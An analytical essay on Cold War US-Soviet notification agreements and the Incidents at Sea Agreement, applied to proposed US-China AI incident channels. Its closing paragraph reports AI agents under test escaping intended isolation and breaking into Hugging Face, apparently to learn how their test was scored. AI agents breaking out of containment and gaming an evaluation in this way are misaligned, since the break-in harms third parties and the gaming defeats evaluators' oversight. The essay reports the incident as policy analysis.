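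U.S. officials apparently did not think in 2022 that launch notices were always enough. When Putin announced a special regime of duty for Russia's nuclear forces, the United States postponed an intercontinental missile test, although it could have gone ahead and announced the launch through the centers. Officials may have doubted that Moscow would believe the notice at such a moment, or they may have wanted to show restraint.

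Gottemoeller and Zhukov also write that the notifications exchanged during the invasion helped clear up potential misperceptions about the movements of nuclear forces. They give no example of a misperception that a notification corrected. The claim may well be true, but it rests largely on the word of people who know the system well.

Records from the warning centers could provide a better test. If launch notices help, American officers should have held fewer emergency conferences about Soviet and Russian test launches after 1988, allowing for changes in the number of tests. Senators Hart and Goldwater's count ends in June 1980, so this test would need a similar count for later years. Even without one, it seems reasonable to think that launch notices prevent some unnecessary alarms, because they tell the crews what to expect. There is much less reason to think that thousands of treaty messages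 a year would make a frightened government trust an unusual message.

### What still flows

Washington and Moscow have stopped sending each other most nuclear notifications, but they still give notice of missile launches. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that notifications under New START ended within months of Russia's suspension in 2023, and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. A month later, a reporter asked Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, whether Washington had announced its latest Minuteman III missile test. He answered that the 1988 agreement on launch notices "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). In August the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Moscow still sends launch notices to the United States on a mutual basis, as RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять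 о пусках ракет* (2026) reported. The two governments kept the launch notices, which help prevent a missile test from causing alarm, even after they stopped the messages that helped verify New START. This suggests that they value the launch notices for their own sake.

The notices have also continued despite little other diplomacy between the two countries. In October 2026 Ryabkov said that they had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings of senior officials at multilateral events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026). This counts against the view that the launch agreement was only a symbol of the good relations of 1988, which ended long ago. It is weaker evidence that the notices prevent wars, because they take little effort to send and each government receives the other's in return. Moscow also used them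 politically in August, when it cited its exchange with Washington to argue that the appeal by 41 governments was not addressed to Russia.

The centers' narrow design probably helped the notices continue. The launch agreement is separate from New START and has no end date, and either government must give 12 months' written notice to leave it. Officials can keep sending the notices without agreeing about Ukraine or meeting each other. The talks on nuclear doctrine that Nunn and Warner wanted would have needed more cooperation and would probably have stopped along with the rest of the dialogue.

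## Whether the agreements made Americans complacent

Launch notices take little effort to send, but critics of arms control feared that agreements with Moscow would make Americans feel safer than they were, and that the United States would then let its defenses weaken.

To do net harm by making Americans complacent, an agreement must reassure voters or officials enough that they become less willing to pay for weapons, keep forces alert or hold out for stricter treaties. Soviet leaders must also relax less than the Americans do, because otherwise neither side gains on the other. Finally, the harm from complacency must be larger than whatever the agreement contributes to preventing an accidental war.

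### Who made the argument

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, argued in *Newsweek* in 1983 that people in a democracy will not make sacrifices for defense unless they feel in danger, and that apparent cooperation with Moscow weakens that feeling (cited in American Foreign Relations, *Arms Control and Disarmament*). By this reasoning, even an agreement with harmless terms is risky, because the appearance of cooperation makes the public less willing to sacrifice for defense.

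Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Perle rejected the idea that treaties could make the world safer. Others shared his view. Wittner notes that members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the SALT II arms treaty, took posts in the Reagan administration.

Yet Perle and Robert Linhard, a special assistant to the president, led the American delegation that reached agreement on the risk reduction centers in May 1987, according to a statement at the Reagan Library. Hermann, in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, calls the result a "pale version" of the original proposal. Perle's views gave him a reason to want more limited centers, though Moscow also pressed for narrower ones. Perhaps he thought that an office for exchanging notices was too routine to make anyone complacent.

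In the 1970s, critics of détente mostly attacked the larger arms treaties. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs in Time, Kissinger called some of these critics "theologians" because they believed that nothing the Kremlin was willing to sign could be in the American interest. That objection does not depend on how the public reacts. Kissinger's own worry was closer to Perle's. He thought arms talks might become "a safety valve for Soviet expansionism", since people would respond to each aggressive Soviet move by arguing that the talks now mattered even more.

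Others pointed to the military balance. In Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, Admiral Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that American military power "has clearly peaked and is now declining", and the arms control analyst Donald Brennan warned that the Soviet Union would pull ahead if funding stayed tight. Asman (1983), in *The Limits of Arm Control*, a Heritage Foundation report, complained that advocates cheered the mere existence of talks while Moscow gained the advantage. Trachtenberg (2025) makes a recent version of the case in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that arms control cannot bring stability because the parties want different things from it.

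Most of this criticism does not apply to the notification agreements. A treaty that froze the number of American missiles might leave the country weaker even if nobody became complacent. The agreements of 1971 to 1988 set no such limits, so they could weaken American defenses only by changing people's attitudes.

### Whether Moscow was immune

Perle assumes that Soviet leaders could keep up military spending without a frightened public. That seems right, since they faced no competitive elections, but they did face resistance inside their own government. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, cites a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to reach the 1974 Vladivostok accord on strategic arms. In the Time extract, Kissinger remembers Brezhnev saying that if he accepted an American demand about multiple-warhead missiles, "I will be destroyed."

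Both remarks were useful in a negotiation, so Brezhnev's side may have exaggerated. Even if accurate, they only show that some Soviet officials opposed concessions, not that an agreement made those officials less watchful. The Soviet arsenal also grew quickly throughout the 1970s. The critics were probably right that any complacency the agreements caused would have affected the United States more.

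### What happened to American spending

The most direct test is in *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a collection of case studies that the US arms control agency commissioned. In it, Sean Lynn-Jones examined whether agreements lull a government into complacency or stimulate it to arm more. According to Foreign Affairs, the book's answer to whether agreements had lulled the United States into spending less was "quite the contrary". The agency had an institutional interest in that answer, but it served an administration that Miller had called unenthusiastic about arms control.

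American politics helps explain how an agreement could raise spending. According to Miller, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs would support SALT I, the 1972 arms agreements, only if the United States also pursued a broad program of new strategic weapons. Cameron also finds that the United States improved its arsenal while it negotiated, which reassured allies and critics at home. Between 1971 and 1980, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled.

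The notification agreements probably did not have this stimulating effect. They took nothing away from the Pentagon, so no president had to compensate the generals for accepting them, and they did not need the Senate's consent. It is also hard to believe that a little-known promise to report accidents made Washington stop arming, when the two famous SALT agreements, which limited actual weapons, did not.

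The comparison is limited because nobody knows whether Washington would have spent even more on weapons without SALT. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* questions a related claim, that American weapons spending produced the arms agreements. Spending and treaties can rise together without either causing the other.

The timing of the small agreements does not suggest that they made Americans complacent either. American military spending was about 9% of the economy in 1968, 7% in 1971, under 5% in 1979 and 6% in 1986. The table shows the agreements alongside the inflation-adjusted defense budget.

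| Agreement | Defense budget around that time | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 accidents agreement | Had been falling since 1968 | Withdrawal from Vietnam |
| 1973 prevention agreement | Fell until the mid-1970s, then rose | End of the American war in Vietnam; later, Soviet interventions abroad |
| 1987 centers and 1988 launch agreement | Had already begun to fall after a peak in the mid-1980s | Budget deficits; then the end of the Cold War |

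The budget was already falling when Nixon's government signed the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and Vietnam is the obvious reason. Arbatov reports that the number of American troops in the Asia-Pacific and other regions fell by 65% from its 1968 level. He says the public had turned against military intervention while inflation rose and the economy struggled. Any complacency caused by the agreement would be tiny by comparison. SALT I followed eight months later, so even a measurable change in attitudes could have come from that larger and much better publicized agreement.

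The rise in the late 1970s is harder for the critics to explain, because the agreements of 1971 and 1973 were still in force. According to The New York Review of Books, Jimmy Carter talked in 1976 of cutting the defense budget by seven billion dollars a year, but by 1980 he was promising yearly increases. The Review attributed the change partly to Soviet support for foreign troops in Angola, Ethiopia, Cambodia and South Yemen. If the agreements made Americans complacent at all, the effect wore off within a few years.

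Spending fell further after 1988. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, Bunn describes pressure for a "peace dividend" as the superpower confrontation collapsed. That pressure was a response to a real change in the danger, and a government that spends less because its rival is less threatening is not complacent, even if it has also just signed an agreement.

### Which fear an agreement calms

Polls from the period show little sign that the public had become complacent. In March 1979 the Committee on the Present Danger published a survey in which only 20% of respondents supported SALT II. Of those with an opinion, 71% opposed the treaty or wanted more protection for American interests first. The committee was campaigning against the treaty, so its questions may have favored that result. But other sources also describe growing concern. Walker wrote in *The Myths of Defense* in 1979 that public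 concern was returning after the "doldrums" that followed Vietnam, and Walsh concludes that Paul Nitze and other critics convinced both elites and the public that the Soviet threat was growing.

Opinion then swung again. Miller notes that in 1980 Democrats thought supporters of a nuclear freeze slightly eccentric, but by the time he wrote, all but one of the party's presidential contenders had endorsed a freeze. He argues that such reversals happened because Americans feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and the political climate depended on which fear was stronger.

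Perle worried that agreements would calm the fear of the Soviet Union that made people willing to pay for weapons. But a promise to report accidents mainly addresses the fear of nuclear war, which made people want fewer weapons. Calming that fear could make it easier to win support for a military build-up. Peter Blaker, a British minister whose government intended to keep its nuclear weapons, used the 1971 agreement in roughly this way when he cited it to Parliament in 1982.

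Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981 is a larger example. He offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed 1,100 of its own. Wittner reports one official's claim that the administration chose an offer the Soviets were bound to refuse, so that it could calm the public and still deploy the missiles. Other administration officials denied designing the offer to fail but agreed that antinuclear feeling had prompted it.

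The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War is the small agreement most likely to have calmed Americans' fear of Moscow, because in it the two leaders publicly renounced confrontation. But American leaders did not rely on it, as the nuclear alert of October 1973 showed. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were even less able to reassure the public, although the Los Angeles Times reported that they would announce large bomber exercises, which were not on the original list of notices.

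The agreements might also have made lower-ranking people responsible for preventing accidents complacent. NORAD's failure to get a separate test computer before the 1979 false alarm is the kind of lapse that complacency could have caused. But blaming the 1971 agreement would require evidence that an official thought the computer less urgent because Washington could send Moscow a message, and the only known reason for the failure is a lack of money.

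Kissinger noticed that arms control could also distort defense policy by drawing attention away from conventional forces. In the Time extract, he says that both supporters and opponents of SALT neglected these forces, even though nuclear parity made them more important. The long argument about missiles, which occupied hawks as much as anyone, caused this neglect. Agreements on accidents and launch notifications attracted too little attention to have had the same effect.

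### Deception, spying and misplaced trust

Critics could also object to the channels themselves. Blechman and Krepon conceded that the centers might help Moscow mislead and spy on the United States, but argued that such risks arose from the Soviet-American relationship rather than from the centers.

This is a good answer on disinformation, because Moscow could already lie through its embassy or the hotline. It is weaker on intelligence, because the Soviet liaison officers in their plan, and the video links they wanted the governments to consider, would have created new chances to gather it. Leaving these out removed most of that danger, since the two sides then exchanged only facts they had decided to disclose.

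Blechman and Krepon also named reassuring "concerned publics" as one of the centers' purposes. Perle would have seen that as a drawback. He would have been right only if the reassurance was undeserved, and a center that prevents some mistakes gives people good reason to worry a little less.

Moscow could still have falsely announced that a stray missile carried no nuclear weapon. The lie might have disguised a single missile sent to blind warning radars with a high-altitude explosion, though not the hundreds of missiles needed to destroy the American arsenal. An American commander who believed the message might have lost several minutes. The sensible precaution is to treat a message as one piece of evidence and keep tracking the missile, which warning crews would do anyway.

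American officials are not known to have lowered their guard during a Cold War crisis or false alarm because of a message from Moscow. This is limited evidence against complacency, because Moscow is not known to have attempted a serious deception through the agreements' channels, and people who have received accurate notices for decades may be easier to fool. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American officials made the mistake of using the agreements too little, and did not ask Moscow for a message.

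### The complaint from advocates of disarmament

People who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or cut them deeply had the opposite objection. They feared that governments would offer modest agreements in place of larger ones. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and military advantage) and argues that successful agreements to limit arms have usually served more than one. This distinction helps explain why hawks and disarmers could both be dissatisfied. A duty to announce missile launches serves stability almost exclusively, so it offers little to people who want fewer missiles or to people who want an edge over Moscow.

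Miller describes liberals who had concluded by the early 1980s that strategic arms control merely legitimized the arms race. He interprets the freeze movement as a revolt against experts who wanted to manage the arms race instead of ending it. He adds that several treaties banned nuclear weapons from places that had none, such as Antarctica and the seabed.

Barnet (1983) was more hopeful. He thought limited agreements could create a political climate in which the superpowers might move to a different system of security, but only under certain conditions. The first was that both sides must feel safer. So Barnet wanted an agreement to produce the sense of safety that Perle feared. They disagreed about whether Americans who felt safer would demand deeper cuts or stop paying attention.

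The timing of the 1971 and 1987 agreements gives the substitution argument little support. The accidents agreement came eight months before SALT I, and the agreement on the centers came three months before the two governments signed the INF Treaty. Each small agreement came out of a period of negotiation that also produced a large one.

The critics have a better example in 1973, when the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War gave Nixon and Brezhnev something impressive to sign at a summit that produced no new arms treaty. If they had left with nothing, they might have faced more pressure to limit weapons. But an embarrassing summit would not have ended the Pentagon's opposition to a stricter treaty. During SALT I, Nixon and Kissinger had not pursued a ban on multiple warheads, partly because Defense Secretary Laird and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed one.

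Miller gives a similar account of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and did not think the Senate would approve a full ban without their support. A supporter of disarmament could answer that the partial ban also cleared the air of fallout, which removed one of the public's best reasons to demand more. That argument is serious for test bans but much less convincing for launch notices, because there had been no public protests demanding them.

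The 1988 launch agreement comes closest to having literally substituted for a larger treaty, because the two governments split it off from an unfinished treaty on strategic arms. Davis (2012), a Cold War paper that the Nautilus Institute released decades later, defends accepting whatever limits are available because some are better than none. Washington and Moscow did not have to settle for the smaller agreement for long, since they signed the larger treaty, START I, three years later.

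## Comparison with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their warships and military aircraft at sea. Its effects are easier to measure than those of the 1971 and 1973 agreements, because navies can count collisions but nobody can count the wars an agreement prevented. Sean Lynn-Jones called the 1972 agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article, and many later writers agree. Its record can help show whether the 1971 and 1973 agreements were badly designed or only dealt with events that are harder to observe.

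### Rules, signals and meetings

During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into a worldwide fleet, and the Soviet and American navies began to follow each other. McKinney (2019) recounts in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of David Winkler's history of these encounters, that opposing warships rubbed hulls in the Sea of Japan in 1967. Pedrozo (2012) writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Washington had proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner signed the agreement for the United States and later, as a senator, helped propose the risk reduction centers.

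The agreement mostly sets rules for specific acts. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. A ship watching another must not endanger it or hamper its movements, and must keep clear while the other ship launches aircraft. Captains may not stage mock attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. The Federation of American Scientists says each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships.

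Standard signals let captains communicate without a common language. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples from a US Navy instruction. "UY2" means that a ship is preparing a missile exercise, and "ZL3" means that its crew received a signal but did not understand it.

Under the agreement, a navy complains through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, and delegations from both navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. American officers stamped the meeting papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. At one meeting in the 1980s, away from the press, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

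The agreement has two large gaps. It applies only on the high seas, and *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. Such encounters could involve the submarines that carried nuclear missiles.

### How far incidents fell

The most specific figure is that, two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. Pedrozo, a professor at the US Naval War College, took it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral, and does not define an incident or say who did the counting.

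According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, Winkler's book lists about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since then. The book runs to 2016, so the averages are about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, only a small decline. But the lists are no better a guide to the size of the decline than Pedrozo's figure. The second list includes encounters with China, and after 1972 officers had a new reason to record minor breaches. The first list must also leave out many incidents if there really were 100 a year by the end of the 1960s.

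Incident reporting is still patchy. In its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), the U.S. Navy told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russian forces and that this weakened the American position at the annual meetings.

US Navy leaders had no doubt that incidents had declined. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". His praise is more credible because he served an administration that was unenthusiastic about arms control, but he was also praising his own service's work.

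The October 1973 war offers some evidence that the 1972 agreement reduced incidents. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between the two navies. At a worldwide rate of 100 incidents a year, or about two a week, one would have expected at least a few in three weeks with so many ships close together. During the same weeks, the two governments accused each other of bad faith, and the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War did little to stop the accusations.

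### How the navies settled complaints

Winkler thinks the attaché channel and the yearly meetings were essential to the agreement's survival. His dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that these contacts between the navies changed their behavior more than ordinary diplomacy did.

An airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage at the start of the first review, in May 1973. Winkler (2016) writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that Vice Admiral Weinel falsely told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching the bags. The Soviet admiral ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

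The meetings continued even when relations were much worse. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow and raised the incidents, but did not go sightseeing.

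In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Foley, the Pacific Fleet commander, summed up the message as "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said the Soviets did.

That is close to evidence of a complaint under the agreement followed by a change in behavior, which most cases involving the 1971 accidents agreement lack. But the witness is an American admiral, and McKinney criticizes Winkler for using almost no Russian sources. Without the Soviet orders, one cannot be sure why the harassment stopped. The evidence of a change on the American side is firmer. Lehman said in 1983 that Soviet officers had objected to how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and that the US Navy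 had changed its procedures.

The Soviet navy also had a political reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who attended the talks, thought the navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. It would have lost this prestige if the agreement had collapsed, which seems to have improved compliance.

### Other reasons for the decline

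Incidents had already fallen once before the 1972 agreement. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) reports a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969 and attributes it partly to American expressions of concern. The number rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. A comparison that starts in 1970 will therefore make the agreement look more effective than one that starts in 1969.

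They also list reasons both governments wanted fewer incidents by then. Crowded fleets made escalation more likely, and each side could now harass the other's intelligence ships. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that naval leaders worried about the judgment of their young captains. Moscow could have given those captains stricter orders without signing an agreement.

The negotiations were also easy, taking only two nine-day sessions, which suggests that the two navies wanted much the same thing. Kissinger, in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, told Nixon that the first round had produced an understanding covering all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviets were willing to put off issues, mostly about aircraft, that the Americans were not ready to discuss.

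Détente cannot explain the whole decline, because it had collapsed by 1980 and Lehman still saw far fewer incidents in 1985. More experienced Soviet captains and new international collision rules, which took effect in 1977, are more plausible explanations. But the collision rules were not written to stop mock attacks. Even when two navies both want fewer dangerous encounters, they have to settle which maneuvers count as dangerous, and the agreement did that. The agreement probably deserves a good part of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

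Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more skeptical. In a talk summarized on the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he argued that the agreement did not ease tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation". The two navies did continue to follow and spy on each other, but confrontations are less likely to kill anyone when ships keep their distance, and the negotiators had not promised to end the rivalry.

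### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988 the American warships Yorktown and Caron entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's coastal waters peacefully. Moscow held that foreign warships had no such right there. According to the ships' own reports, quoted in *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves 1993), a Soviet frigate radioed the Caron, "I am authorized to strike," and hit its side. Another frigate deliberately shouldered the Yorktown and damaged two of its missiles.

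The USS Caron reported a violation of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but Moscow could answer that it had broken no rule because the agreement covers only the high seas. That defense was weaker in August 1979, when Soviet warplanes staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea. Unless the destroyers were in Soviet waters, each attack broke one of the agreement's clearest rules.

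The 1988 collisions were deliberate, and the frigate's message suggests that its captain was following orders. The agreement works best against reckless captains and honest misunderstandings. It can do much less when a government or senior commander wants to frighten the other side. *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) describes a later example, in which a Russian attack plane flew low over the USS Donald Cook in April 2014. The commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet later said the purpose had been to show resolve. Putin called the flight "hooliganism" and said it had not been his decision.

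Still, the yearly meeting helped with a dispute that the rules did not cover. At the 1988 review a Soviet admiral called the American voyages "unnecessarily provocative". The American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off, according to McKinney. In September 1989 Moscow accepted the right of innocent passage, and Washington agreed that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

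By then the two countries' top military officers had signed a similar agreement. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) covers accidental border crossings, lasers and interference with command networks. It reuses the naval signals from 1972, routes complaints through the defense attachés and provides for a joint commission that meets every year. Both militaries evidently thought the 1972 agreement was worth copying.

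### Feature by feature

| Feature | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | Prevention agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the events occur | Daily encounters, dozens of incidents a year | Serious accidents and alarms, rarely | Confrontations that risk nuclear war, very rarely |
| Clarity of the rule | Mostly specific acts | Clear for some launches; otherwise the sender judges the danger | General restraint and consultation |
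| Who carries it out | Captains and pilots | Senior officials, with presidential approval for hotline messages | The two leaders |
| How the parties discuss breaches | Naval attachés and a yearly meeting | A private joint commission | No set forum |
| Public profile | Low | Low, with secret codes | High, especially in Moscow |

The 1971 agreement also had private meetings and a low profile, so these alone cannot explain why the naval agreement did better. The Standing Consultative Commission even met more often than the navies did. Still, privacy probably helped the Soviet admiral admit a pilot's fault, and the publicity around the 1973 agreement tempted both governments to use it for accusations.

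The navies' main advantage was that the victim of a breach was present when it happened. A captain who had to swerve to avoid a Soviet destroyer knew it at once and could report it. Washington might never learn that a Soviet satellite had mistaken sunlight for missiles, in which case its delegates in Geneva could not complain. Each navy could also retaliate in kind, whereas a government that kept quiet about a false alarm usually faced no consequences.

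The naval rules were also easier to apply, because a captain could obey them by following standing orders, without asking anyone in the capital. Under the 1971 agreement, officials in the middle of an alarm had to remember that the agreement existed, decide that it applied and get a message approved.

Clear rules also helped, though the naval rules leave some room for dispute. In June 2019 an American cruiser and a Russian destroyer nearly collided in the Philippine Sea, and each navy blamed the other. But they could at least argue about the ships' courses and the distance between them, while the 1973 agreement contains nothing so concrete for the parties to examine.

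Incidents at sea were frequent, so the navies had constant practice and fresh cases to discuss every year. This made success easier to achieve and much easier to detect. If incidents happen independently at an average of 100 a year, a year with only 40 is almost impossible by chance, so something must have changed. An agreement that cut dangerous misreadings of nuclear accidents by the same 60% would be just as effective, but such misreadings are so rare that a run of quiet years would be little evidence of the reduction.

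The naval agreement's success is also easier to show, because its admirers measure it by incidents rather than wars. By one account, more than 200 American airmen died in clashes with Soviet forces before 1960, and none of those clashes started a war. Fewer incidents should have reduced the risk of a war starting at sea, but nobody knows how large that risk was. There is good evidence that the agreement prevented collisions, but its contribution to preventing nuclear war is nearly as uncertain as that of the other two agreements.

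The 1988 launch notification agreement resembles the 1972 naval agreement more than it does its 1971 predecessor. Missile tests are fairly frequent, and each side must announce them regardless of how dangerous anyone judges them to be. A permanent staff sends the notices, and the other side's satellites can detect an unannounced launch.

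## What this record implies for AI incident notification

Several recent proposals would give the United States and China a channel like the Cold War ones for emergencies involving artificial intelligence. The channel would be used in cases such as a malfunction in which one country's AI system attacks computers in the other, whose government might think the attack was deliberate. The proposals borrow from different arrangements, some of which worked much better than others.

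### What the proposals borrow

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. They suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American nuclear center, host the American end of an AI channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. For the Chinese end, they suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator. The two staffs would send each other technical facts about malfunctions, thefts and misuse, and exchange regular messages to keep the channel working.

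Because every message would be voluntary, the AI channel should be easier to agree on. But treaties required nearly all the messages that the nuclear centers exchanged. Officials running the AI channel would have to find something to write about in quiet months, or they would practice little more than testing the line.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University prefers a hotline between the US and Chinese militaries. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The 1971 accidents agreement covers much the same cases. A government can notify the other much sooner if it is allowed to say that it does not yet know the cause.

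Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also want limits on conduct. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. This limit is more specific than the 1973 pledges but about as hard to check, because the victim of an attack cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the regular talks between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews most resemble the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, whose yearly meetings gave the American and Soviet navies a place to complain. The US-China talks are a less encouraging model, because China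 cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

### What exists so far

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI incident channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House wrote "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two terms probably mean the same thing, but neither government has published a definition of either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

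A few days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). A week after the summit, he still planned to propose a notification process (Courtenay Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). The two governments seem to have announced the channel before working out how to use it.

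Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. That focus is sensible, and the secret codes of 1976 were also best suited to reporting a government's own incidents.

The US and Chinese governments held their September exchange on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They planned to discuss AI again in November but had not announced a date by the 17th. On the 24th, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the meeting as scheduled for that month.

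The AI talks are fragile because they depend on trade talks and could end with the next tariff dispute, whereas the nuclear launch notices have their own agreement. At the September summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that an earlier dialogue on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed.

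More countries have joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but its wording is soft. Six governments and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026 and left it open to others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Neither list includes the United States or China.

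The signers of the Paris Call describe rapid alert systems as "essential", but they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and named no office to receive alerts. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

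Companies signed the Call too, including the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas only governments were parties to the Cold War agreements. An American developer could therefore cite the Call as a reason to warn a foreign government directly, even if the US government did nothing.

Laws in California and New York set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report them within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report them within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, but the 1971 agreement had no penalty.

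| Arrangement | Who informs whom | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 accidents agreement | Each government informs the other | Mainly nuclear incidents and warning signals that could create a risk of nuclear war | "Immediately" |
| 1988 launch agreement | Each government informs the other | Every long-range ballistic missile launch | At least 24 hours before |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Each government informs the other | Serious incidents, with no published definition | No published deadline |
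| Paris Call, 2026 | Companies and governments inform each other | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | "Timely" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers inform the state | Serious safety incidents | Within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers inform the state | Serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours |

The requirement to notify "immediately" meant little when each government judged the danger for itself, even though it sounds much stricter than a 15-day deadline. The state laws have a different gap, because developers report to state authorities and a foreign government learns nothing unless an official passes the information on.

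### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company had meant to isolate the agents, but they broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers around the world share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

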